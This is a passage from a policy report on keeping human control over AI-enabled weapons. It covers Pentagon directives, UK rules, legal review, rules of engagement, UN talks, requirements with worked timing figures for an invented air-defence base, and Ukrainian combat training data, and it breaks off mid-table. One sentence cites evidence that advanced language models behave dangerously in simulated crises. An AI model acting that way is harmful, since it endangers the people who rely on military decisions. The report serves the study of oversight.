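This exemption has a practical justification, because a crew cannot approve each interception in time, and navies and armies have long used such defences against missiles. But supervision is most likely to be nominal during a massed attack, such as the twelve drones that arrive together at the base. The exempt systems must still pass testing and legal review, so control over them depends heavily on whether the tests cover the crew and its workload.

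Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. It objected, among other things, that the department can waive the senior review and that the policy does not cover other agencies such as the CIA. The directive is also weak because it is internal policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Nobody outside the department has a way to enforce it comparable to the fines in the EU AI Act. A company that breaches its high-risk duties under that act will face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

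### The deadline of September 2026

Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the 2012 directive, described the 2023 text as the directive's first major update in over a decade. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue the next update and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

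The memorandum commits the government to "controllable" AI and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. NATO's description of control is similar but also requires that people be able to act in time. Without that condition, an officer who learns of a wrong shot the next morning and then changes the settings has monitored an outcome and taken corrective action, even though it was too late to prevent the shot.

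Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps preserve control over updates, since a supplier could not quietly replace the classifier at the base. It also removes a check that suppliers might have wanted to keep. A Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June 2026 described a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which runs the company's models on its classified networks. Anthropic insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

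The memorandum alarmed some in Congress. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the human judgment of commanders and operators. He wrote that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow termination.

Analysts also disagreed about what an update should change. CSIS argued for a wider definition that treats a whole software-driven kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for a more limited update. The definition matters for human control because a review of the interceptor alone could miss decisions that software makes earlier in the chain, such as how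 to rank targets or assign them to weapons.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and by early December there was no public sign of a new directive. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 23 September 2026) still treated the existing senior review as current and its revision as a proposal. An unpublished update is possible, but the January 2023 version remains the one in public use.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process legal requirements. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop the system, receive adequate monitoring data and take manual control if it fails, and that the department keep records of how the system selected its targets. A repository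 would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

These provisions would turn a vague phrase into requirements that an inspector can check. They would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that the systems work under realistic conditions, in a year when the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The same draft urges the department to make the most of autonomous weapons. The House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

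### British policy

The UK Ministry of Defence published its policy on AI in defence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in 2022. The policy does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. The policy leaves that choice to those who know the weapon and the mission.

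In November 2024 the ministry published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a set of internal rules that turns its ethical principles into instructions for staff. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior people. The rules cover planning, data, development, testing, use and disposal, so an assessment made at the start is not final. Suppliers have to follow such rules only if the ministry writes them into contracts.

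Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that British defence officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that adversaries would not care about keeping a person in the loop. There is no public record since then of a decision to relax the policy. The published wording leaves some room for such a change, because an officer who sets the area, duration and type of target in advance may already count as appropriately involved. Replacing approval of each target with limits set beforehand could therefore greatly change what British crews do, even if the ministry kept the same wording.

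### Legal review and software updates

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, means or method, so it can begin before a weapon exists. In this review, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The protocol does not specify how states must organise the review or require them to publish the result.

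The United States is not a party, but Wood and Hamilton write that it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. They distinguish this legal review from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, which examines compliance with policy, and from test and evaluation, which establishes what the weapon can do. All three draw on the same evidence. To judge whether the base's system can tell a hostile drone from a hobbyist's, for example, a lawyer needs the testers' figure of 4 per cent.

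That figure applies to one version of the model. Wood and Hamilton argue that armed forces have good reason to retrain models on recent data from the theatre of war, and that even a small change to the data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. Testing a version can take longer than producing the next one. If the base's supplier delivers a new version every seven days and a reviewer needs ten days for each, then after ten weeks the supplier has delivered ten versions and the reviewer has finished seven. The base must then use an old model, use an unreviewed one or decide that some updates do not need review.

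Most rules take the last course but differ in what they count as a large enough change. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews uses changes in a weapon's function as the test. An American memo on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, sets its own test for safety reviews. The memo also calls for legal reviews within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

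| Approval | Change that reopens it |
|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | The algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved weapon |
| Safety review under the counter-drone memo | A material change creates new risk |
| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | The provider did not plan the change in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or the system gets a new purpose |

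Words such as "substantially" and "material" are hard to apply because someone has to decide whether a change meets them before running the test that would show how much has changed. A supplier may sincerely describe a retrained classifier as the same product with better data. The EU rule avoids part of this difficulty by letting a provider describe in advance how a learning system will change, and the assessor approves those changes together with the original system. Changes outside the description need a new assessment if they affect compliance.

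Armed forces could adopt a similar method by agreeing on limits for each system and running every new version through a short standard test. At the base, the limits might require the model to flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless objects, miss no more than 3 hostile drones in 50, classify an object within 15 seconds and propose no new kind of target. A version that met all four limits could enter service at once. The more accurate classifier that takes 40 seconds would go back to the reviewers, because it leaves the operator less time. The method works only if the limits cover the crew as well as the model, and if someone replaces the test examples often enough that suppliers do not train their models to pass them.

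Wood and Hamilton propose instead placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development rather than starting when the weapon is finished. A lawyer who sees an early design can prevent a mistake that would be expensive to correct later. But companies would decide when to ask for this advice, and a company with an awkward problem may prefer not to ask. The government would still need reviewers who had no part in the design.

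The counter-drone memo shows the pressure on those reviewers. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. They must also accept existing test results from other services where these cover the same threat, and may grant interim approval when testing points to a low or manageable risk. People can die because of a delay at a base under attack, but if only a refusal needs a signed explanation, approval becomes the easier choice for a reviewer in doubt. Test results from another service may also be poor evidence of how much control a particular crew has in its own airspace. The department maintains that the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, so human control may depend more on those rules.

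### Doctrine and rules of engagement

Doctrine describes how a force normally fights and who does what. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. Rules of engagement are binding orders for a particular operation. They may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but can never permit what it forbids. A commander can use both doctrine and rules of engagement to change how much control people have over a system without changing its software.

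Air-defence crews, for example, work under one of three degrees of permission to fire:

| Status | What the crew may engage | At the base |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | The operator tracks objects and warns the guards |
| Weapons tight | Only what the crew has positively identified as hostile | The operator needs grounds to call an object hostile before approving a shot |
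| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | An unknown object is a permitted target under this order, though the law still protects civilians |

The commander must also decide what counts as positive identification. If the model's label is enough, "weapons tight" permits the operator to shoot at all 38 harmless objects that the model wrongly flags in a month. If the orders require a second source, such as a recognisable camera picture, the operator has to look at each object, which gives the required 15 seconds per proposal a purpose. A force that adds AI to an old system without rewriting this definition may let the model make the identification without anyone having decided that it should.

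Limits on area and time reduce the number of situations in which an unsupervised system can go wrong. The model flags about 4% of harmless objects as hostile, so with no limits on time or direction, the system would be expected to shoot at 38 of the 950 harmless objects each month. If a tenth of the 950 approach between midnight and four, restricting the system to those hours reduces the expected number of wrong shots to about four. If only a fifth of those 95 objects come from the north, also restricting it to that sector reduces the number to 0.76.

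The calculation assumes that the model makes errors as often at night as by day and that future traffic will resemble past traffic. A foggy night or a new flight path for the rescue team would invalidate it, so commanders also need limits that work when their assumptions are wrong. The cap of six shots at the base barely affects an ordinary night, but it stops the system from emptying its launcher at a flock of geese. Abort criteria serve the same purpose. The commander might order the system to stop firing when its camera or the link to the guards fails, or when air traffic control announces a friendly flight.

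Someone must have the authority to issue, change and cancel these orders, and the crew must know who that is. Commanders often keep the more permissive settings to themselves and delegate the stricter ones. For example, an operator at the base might be allowed to switch from "tight" to "hold" at any time, while only the commander could order "free". An investigator could then establish who permitted a shot. The arrangement also protects junior operators, who can make the system safer without waiting for permission to prevent a mistake.

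### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the United States revised its joint doctrine on targeting, the official procedure for deciding what its forces fire at, without announcing the change or publishing the text. Bloomberg reviewed the document. According to the account in NDTV, a new chapter on the future says that a person initiates actions in present "human in the loop" systems, and describes possible later systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

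However, the doctrine also warns of over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of attacks, whatever tools they use. The revision also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

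A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes came from a process of several years that drew on exercises, wargames and a forecast of future conditions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The reply and the doctrine do not strictly contradict each other, because the official described present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the official's assurance goes further than the department's published policy, which does not require a person in the loop. The official also did not specify which decisions are "critical", and an officer who approves a target list that software drafted may have only nominal control.

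Moving from initiating attacks to monitoring them reverses what happens when a person does nothing. If an officer is overloaded or distracted, no attack happens when people initiate attacks, but attacks go ahead when the machine does. At the base, an operator who gets through only six of twelve proposals would leave six drones untouched if people initiate, and permit six unchecked shots if the machine does. Neither outcome is safe in itself, since any of those drones may be hostile. A force that makes the change therefore has to reassess how many people it needs, how many proposals each can handle and when the system must stop and wait.

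The Senate committee's draft bill would make a new command for robotics and autonomous systems responsible for developing doctrine and for joint training, among other tasks. The Pentagon is already setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin initial operations by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its mission includes building unmanned capabilities rapidly and at scale. If this command also writes the doctrine, the same people will be responsible for getting autonomous weapons into use and for setting limits on them.

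### The UN talks

International rules could give these national policies a common minimum. In 2023, the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout the lifecycle of weapons based on these technologies. When necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and give users appropriate training and instructions. Careful commanders already include similar measures in their orders. The group did not specify how long an operation may last or how a state should check whether its training works.

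In September 2026 the group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, after negotiations in which the United States objected to the words "human control". The experts did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding, A News reported. That question went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. The conference gave the group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take.

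Supporters of a treaty had wanted a mandate to start negotiating binding rules immediately. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, according to A News, urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It pointed to a resolution from a few weeks earlier in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, and warned that delay puts civilians at risk.

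Opponents, reportedly including the United States and Russia, resisted an immediate mandate for binding rules. Some governments regard existing law as adequate. It does apply to autonomous weapons, since the duties to spare civilians and to take precautions cover every attack, but those duties specify little about what must happen before or after an attack. Article 36 requires a review of a new weapon, but existing treaties contain no specific rule on how much time an operator needs, when a retrained model needs another test, or whether anyone must monitor a system in service. Relying on existing law in effect leaves these matters to national policy.

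A binding instrument might not fill that gap. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a text, and negotiators may agree on wording that every government can reconcile with its existing practice. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. If talks under the convention fail to produce one, supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, but the resulting treaty might not include the states that build most of these weapons.

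### Practice behind closed doors

Outsiders can compare these documents but have little means of checking how organisations apply them. After the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the Pentagon about its senior reviews, and officials declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed or when. Some secrecy is legitimate, because publishing a detailed review would show an enemy where a weapon fails. Publishing only the number of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less, and would still show whether the reviews ever stop a weapon.

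KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional audit in which three of ten department officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI projects after deployment. Outsiders can learn from the directive which three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before fielding, but not how much those officials knew about its crew when they signed, or whether the crew has the time and training that the approval assumed.

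## Design documents: requirements and the selection of training data

Whether a crew has the time and information to control a weapon depends heavily on the specification, the part of the contract that describes what the supplier must build. A supplier can build to a requirement such as "when five drones approach together, operators have at least 20 seconds to check each proposal", and a tester can fail a system that does not meet it. A requirement for "appropriate human judgment" is too vague to build to or test against.

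### From task analysis to acceptance test

Engineers usually begin with a task analysis. They break the work into steps and record what information each step needs, how long it takes and what can go wrong. They then allocate each step to the machine or to people. Boardman and McNeish treat the loss of human involvement as a risk that a project has to manage, and recommend reviewing the allocation regularly during development.

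Suppose attackers acquire drones that fly at 50 metres per second, and the invented base has to replace its system. The new radar detects objects 5 kilometres away. Objects at that distance are harder to recognise, so the model needs 20 seconds to classify them and an operator needs another 20 to check each proposal. The engineers might divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Time | Reason |
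|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track objects | Machine | Continuous | Nobody can watch every direction all night |
| Classify them | Machine | 20 seconds for all objects at once | People are slow at comparing radar tracks |
| Decide whether to shoot | Operator | 20 seconds for each object | The guards may know of a friendly flight that is in no database |
| Guide the interceptor to the drone | Machine | 15 seconds | Steering is too fast for a person |

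Engineers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people would produce a different table. The operator would probably spend long periods watching the machine and step in only for the cases that were too hard for it.

Each step then becomes one or more requirements. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the product to be acceptable. Buyer and supplier also agree on an acceptance test, which the system must pass before the buyer takes delivery. For the decision to shoot, the documents might develop as follows:

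1. Policy: a person must be able to check every shot.
2. Task analysis: a check takes 20 seconds and needs the camera picture, the track and the latest reports of friendly flights.
3. Function allocation: the machine proposes and an operator decides.
4. Requirement: when five drones arrive together, operators have at least 20 seconds for each proposal and can reject it until launch.
5. Acceptance test: trained crews face simulated attacks in which the model labels some friendly aircraft as hostile. The system fails if crews run out of time, or shoot at friendly aircraft, more often than the contract allows.

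A requirement can look complete but still be too vague to test. In an example from the University of York, clinicians who supervise an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care "shall" receive a baseline understanding of its AI, because they need to know the AI's limits. "Shall" makes the requirement binding, but a tester still cannot tell how much understanding is enough. A testable version might require clinicians to recognise nine out of ten simulated pump faults within a minute.

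### Blank thresholds

NATO's HFM-330 group drafted example requirements for each of its six dimensions of control. Boardman and McNeish reproduce these requirements with the thresholds left as blanks in square brackets for each project to fill in. They expect many of the acceptance tests to involve users in a live or simulated environment. The right-hand column below fills in the blanks with invented values for the base.

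| The system must give a trained person | A possible threshold at the base |
|---|---|
| [Sufficient freedom of choice] to influence it | The operator can approve, reject, postpone or choose another target, each with no more than two actions |
| [Sufficient time] to understand, predict, decide and act | 20 seconds per proposal with five drones at once, in 95 attacks out of 100 |
| The information for a [sufficiently accurate] understanding of the situation | When testers pause a simulation, the operator can locate every friendly aircraft in nine pauses out of ten |
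| The information for a [sufficiently accurate] understanding of the system's state | Within 10 seconds of a camera failure, the operator can say that the labels now rest on radar alone |
| The information to predict its behaviour with [sufficient accuracy] | The operator correctly predicts the model's label for 17 of 20 recorded objects |

The values in the right-hand column are easy to invent but hard to justify. Engineers can measure how long a check takes, but they can only infer understanding from an operator's answers or decisions. An operator may locate every aircraft on the screen and still misjudge what one of them is about to do. According to a summary by NATO's science and technology organisation (STO), the NATO symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper ended with a call for robust measures of human control.

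Even with a perfect measure, someone has to set the threshold. Deciding that nine pauses out of ten are enough means accepting that the operator will sometimes lose track of a friendly aircraft. Because this decision is about risk to other people, a commander or minister should make it rather than an engineer. A strict threshold may also lead to deaths, because an operator who waits for certainty may let a hostile drone through. Suppliers will press for a threshold that their existing product meets.

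Every example also refers to an "appropriately trained" person without specifying the training. If crews fail the acceptance test, the supplier can blame their training and the buyer can blame the screen. The contract therefore needs to specify the course that crews take before the test.

Medical regulation shows how to make a vague threshold more specific. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, illustrates guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the example of a tool that predicts sepsis. The manufacturer should assess whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the AI is in it. A tester can ask a clinician both questions and score the answers.

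The choice of test matters as much as the threshold. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to check the oversight duties in the EU AI Act, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An assessor with a checklist would confirm that the base's screen has a "reject" button, while an experiment would show whether operators press it when the model is wrong. A supplier given the choice will usually prefer the checklist, so the buyer has to specify the experiment in the contract.

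Buyers also need a way to discover requirements nobody has thought of. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, point out that engineers have mature methods for deriving safety, security and privacy requirements, but nothing comparable for human oversight. Their method sorts systems by how much people control them and how transparent they are, then pairs each type of system with each of five human roles, such as operator, reviewer and auditor. Each pairing suggests a way responsibility can fail. For example, a reviewer who has to approve opaque results lacks the information to judge them. At the base, an analyst who noticed this would add a requirement to show the camera picture beside the model's label.

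Mao and colleagues tested the method on 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each participant wrote requirements for one medical documentation system with a conventional method and for another with the new one. Two experts scored the documents from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each. Consistency rose from 3.67 to 4.46, but completeness hardly changed, from 3.63 to 3.67. Yet the participants thought the new method was clearly more complete. The result is tentative because the sample was small and mostly students, but it suggests that a more orderly specification can make its writers overconfident that nothing is missing.

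### The time requirement

Time is the easiest blank to fill, because most of it is arithmetic. A drone that the radar detects at 5,000 metres and that flies at 50 metres per second reaches the base after 100 seconds. Classification takes 20 of those and interception 15:

time for judgment = 5,000 ÷ 50 − 20 − 15 = 65 seconds

Checking five drones at 20 seconds each takes 100 seconds. One operator can check only three in time, so a system with one operator fails the requirement. With two operators, one checks three drones and the other checks two. The busier operator needs 60 seconds, so the system passes with 5 seconds to spare.

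That margin is too small if checks vary in length. Suppose they take 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and that their lengths are roughly normally distributed and independent of one another. Three checks in a row then take 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7 seconds, and they exceed 65 seconds in about 28 per cent of attacks. This system would still meet a specification that mentioned only the average. To finish all three checks in 95 attacks out of 100, the busier operator needs about 74 seconds, which the buyer can provide by extending the radar's range to 5.5 kilometres.

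Adding a second operator keeps people in control in real time but divides that control between them. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) illustrates this with the Reaper, an armed drone whose pilot and sensor operator often work with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each can understand only part of the situation as long as the group together understands all of it and its members talk to each other. The base's two operators can finish six checks in 60 seconds, so they have time to check one drone twice by mistake, but not two drones. Each screen should therefore show which drone the other operator is checking.

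Earlier detection would let one person keep control over every shot. A single operator needs 100 seconds for judgment and the machines need 35, so the radar would have to detect drones at 6.75 kilometres. At that distance, an object covers only a little more than half as many pixels in the camera image as at 5 kilometres, so the check may take longer than 20 seconds. A faster model would not be enough by itself, because even if classification took no time, the operator would have only 85 seconds, enough for four drones.

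The commander could instead set limits in advance, such as allowing the system to fire without approval at anything that flies straight at the base from the north at more than 40 metres per second. If three of the five drones met those conditions, one operator could check the other two in 40 seconds. The written requirement might look satisfied, but people would now have prior control instead of real-time control over three of the five shots.

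Prior control depends on foresight. In an example from van Diggelen and colleagues, an officer programs a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. The officer controls the drone as long as events match the plan, but may lose control if a funeral procession crosses the route. Van Diggelen and colleagues regard the original Harpy's maximum flight time as a design feature that supports control, because its user has to predict only two hours ahead. A user of the Harpy NG has to predict nine hours ahead.

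A buyer who chooses limits in advance therefore needs different requirements. One of HFM-330's example requirements is for information about the likely future situation in which the system will act unsupervised. For the base, this could mean a planning screen that shows registered flights, weather and bird movements for the coming night. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider such interfaces much less well understood than those for supervision, so the thresholds would be harder to set.

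A force can also slow the operation, at least where it sets the pace. Devitt (2023) observes in *Meaningful Human Command* that human-factors researchers tend to recommend changing the interface or the division of tasks rather than slowing the tempo. The base cannot slow down its attackers, but a headquarters that uses AI to suggest targets for its own strikes can require the software to send each officer no more than, say, six proposals an hour.

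### Training data as a design decision

Requirements for the screen and the crew determine what people can do with a model's output, but the output itself depends largely on the training data. Developers show the model examples that people have labelled and adjust it until its labels mostly match the human ones. An operator can later reject a single mistake but cannot change the model's tendency to make it, and may never learn of an object that the model failed to flag.

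A requirement for overall accuracy can miss failures on rare kinds of object. Suppose 20 of the supplier's 100,000 images show rescue drones. A model that mislabels all 20 can still be right about 99.98 per cent of the images, and so meet a requirement for 99 per cent accuracy. The buyer should therefore set a maximum error rate for each kind of object that matters. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate for rescue drones is below 5 per cent, a tester needs about 60 independent examples, all labelled correctly. With 20 examples, all labelled correctly, the tester could show only that the rate is below about 14 per cent.

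Labels depend on a definition and on the people who apply it. "Hostile" could mean that a drone carries a weapon, that the enemy is flying it or that it is heading for the base. A labeller can sometimes see a weapon in a picture but can rarely tell who is flying the drone. Both armies in Ukraine have flown the same makes of commercial quadcopter, so a labeller who marks every quadcopter over the front as hostile trains the model to classify a hobbyist's camera drone near the base as hostile too. The specification should fix the definition and require two people to label a sample of images independently. If they disagree about 15 images in 100, the definition needs work before training begins.

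Developers also choose what the model predicts, and a choice that seems practical can build in bias. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) cites a tool, meant to reduce costs, that recommended which American patients should get additional care. It processed millions of patients and substantially disadvantaged black patients, because it used expected spending as a stand-in for medical need and the health system spent less on black patients than on others who were equally ill. A doctor could question a recommendation, but the patients who most needed help might never appear on the list.

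A model also tends to do worse in places its training data do not cover, a mismatch known as distribution shift. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025) traces many biases to limited or unrepresentative training sets, and counts any use of an AI system outside its training as a more general form of bias. Images from a snow-covered plain may prepare a model poorly for a coastal base with fog and geese. Distribution shift is partly a procurement decision, because the buyer can ask for images from the intended theatre or restrict where the system may operate without an operator's approval.

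Synthetic data can fill some gaps in the training data. A developer can render thousands of images of a rescue drone in fog, at dusk and from below, without waiting to photograph one in those conditions. But the images reproduce the assumptions of whoever built the simulator, and a model may learn to recognise the simulator's fog instead of the drone. A buyer who accepts synthetic images for training should still require real ones for the acceptance test.

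### Battlefield data from Ukraine

Ukraine offers the largest current example of training AI on real war data. In January 2026 it opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for training and testing models. According to CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, the reasoning behind such access is that anyone who wants credible autonomous systems must train them in real war conditions. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using the Dataroom by 11 June, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*.

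In March Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, opened battlefield data to allies. He said it includes millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). In August the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, another Ukrainian platform, where up to 12 British companies can train models on 5 million frames (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). An American company, Enabled Intelligence, plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

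Real footage shows smoke, camouflage, broken pictures and an enemy who is trying to hide, all of which are hard to stage on a test range. The published quantities are a weaker guide to its value, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, and 5 million consecutive frames at 25 per second would last less than 56 hours. A buyer needs to know how many separate encounters the frames show, in what weather and seasons, and with what kinds of harmless objects.

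Images of harmless objects are especially important in the training data for a base like the invented one, where such objects make up 950 of every 1,000 arrivals. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) says the Avengers collection includes tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and military drones. Suppose a supplier trains mainly on images like these, and the model then catches all 50 hostile drones in a month but flags 10 per cent of the harmless objects. The operators would receive 145 proposals, 95 of them wrong. The earlier model missed two drones but made only 38 wrong proposals. The new model might look better in a demonstration that used only hostile drones, but make it harder for the crew to check proposals properly.

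Ukraine's defence ministry claims that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry runs the programme, and its 70 per cent figure covers only the targets that the systems helped identify. A buyer assessing human control would also want to know how often the systems flagged something that was not a target, and how often an operator noticed the error.

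Companies train their models inside the protected platform, and the data stay there, which is sensible because the footage could reveal positions and tactics. But the customer receives a model without the images used to train it. EconoTimes reports that public statements on the Dataroom do not specify who holds which rights to the data. A British buyer could ask to send its own inspectors into the platform, or at least require a detailed record of what the supplier used there.

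### Records of a dataset

Developers often call such a record a datasheet. It describes where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they leave out. The record is most useful when each gap in the data leads to a limit on use or a further test:

| Entry for the base's classifier | Consequence |
|---|---|
| All images date from March to October | No firing without approval in winter until a winter test |
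| Twenty images show rescue drones | The supplier must collect more, and the crew must treat every possible rescue drone as unknown |
| Labellers marked a drone as hostile if it carried a visible load | Crews learn that a camera drone with a large battery may trigger a proposal |
| A simulator produced a third of the fog images | Testers report results on real fog separately |
| The licence forbids passing images to other countries | An ally that buys the system needs its own test images |

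Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose two kinds of record for the whole system. A public international database would list autonomous capabilities, such as facial recognition, with their uses, programming techniques and known risks. For each weapon, the developer would keep a longer, mostly confidential record that also covers its components, its outside connections and the risks at each stage from design to deployment. They argue that tracking individual capabilities is more useful than asking whether a whole weapon counts as autonomous, because a harmless function such as route planning may become risky when combined with another.

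The facial-recognition example also shows why suppliers resist detailed datasets. A dataset that distinguishes too few kinds of people and situations limits testing, but finer distinctions take time and money. A buyer who wants separate results for wounded or surrendering people has to pay for the necessary images and labels. Without the labels, a later tester cannot calculate the error rate for those groups.

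### Buying a general-purpose model

Many buyers now adapt a model that another company has trained on a vast and mostly undisclosed collection of data. They can train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, but this does not show them what the model learned before. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it is unlikely to reveal whether that content included a particular kind of rescue drone.

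The cep paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* describes the Maven Smart System, software that helps American operators identify and strike targets. It also warns of emerging evidence that advanced language models behave dangerously in simulated crises. Simulations may not predict how officers would use a model in a real headquarters, but a buyer who cannot inspect the training data has little besides tests to judge the model by.

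The buyer then has to control the model from the outside. Function allocation becomes more important because a language model can produce almost any text, while a classifier can choose only among fixed labels. At the base, the buyer might let a language model summarise the guards' radio messages but not label objects or recommend shots. Even summarising can weaken control. If the summary omits a message that a rescue team is about to launch a drone, the operator may approve a wrong shot even after a careful check.

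To guard against this, the specification could require every line of the summary to link to the original message, and every message about a friendly flight to appear in full. For the acceptance test, the buyer would write new radio logs and keep them secret, because published ones may already be in the model's training data. The contract should also specify the model version and forbid the supplier from replacing it until the buyer has repeated the test. These measures show how the model behaves on the cases the buyer thought of, so they are a weaker safeguard than knowing the data, which might have revealed cases nobody had imagined.

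### Specifications as evidence

A specification is good evidence of what the buyer intended, especially when earlier drafts survive. Conn and colleagues note that requirements during contract negotiations may differ from those at the design stage, and that these changes can introduce vulnerabilities. Suppose the first draft for the base called for one operator and a radar range of 6.75 kilometres, and the buyer later accepted 5 kilometres to save money. If the final version still calls for one operator, that operator has time for only three of the five checks, and the drafts show who made the change.

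The same file cannot show how the system performs, even if the buyer wrote the requirement carefully. The calculation for two operators assumes that a check takes 20 seconds, that both operators are awake and that the model classifies five objects as quickly as one. An engineer may have measured those values or guessed them. If a real crew takes 25 seconds for each check at three in the morning, the busier operator needs 75 seconds for three checks but has only 65.

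## Test and evaluation: trials of the system with its operators

Testers can find out whether a check takes 20 seconds or 25 by timing trained crews in a simulated attack. Such trials are less common than one might expect. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) points out that testers have concentrated on the equipment's performance and reliability and paid little attention to how it fits together with its operators, although this fit can change how well the equipment works.

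### From the model to the mission

A full test programme starts with the model alone and adds the rest of the system in steps. The Pentagon's framework for testing AI has four parts: the model, the integrated system, the system with its users, and the operational test. At the invented base they might look like this:

| Stage | What testers do | What they learn about control | What remains unknown |
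|---|---|---|---|
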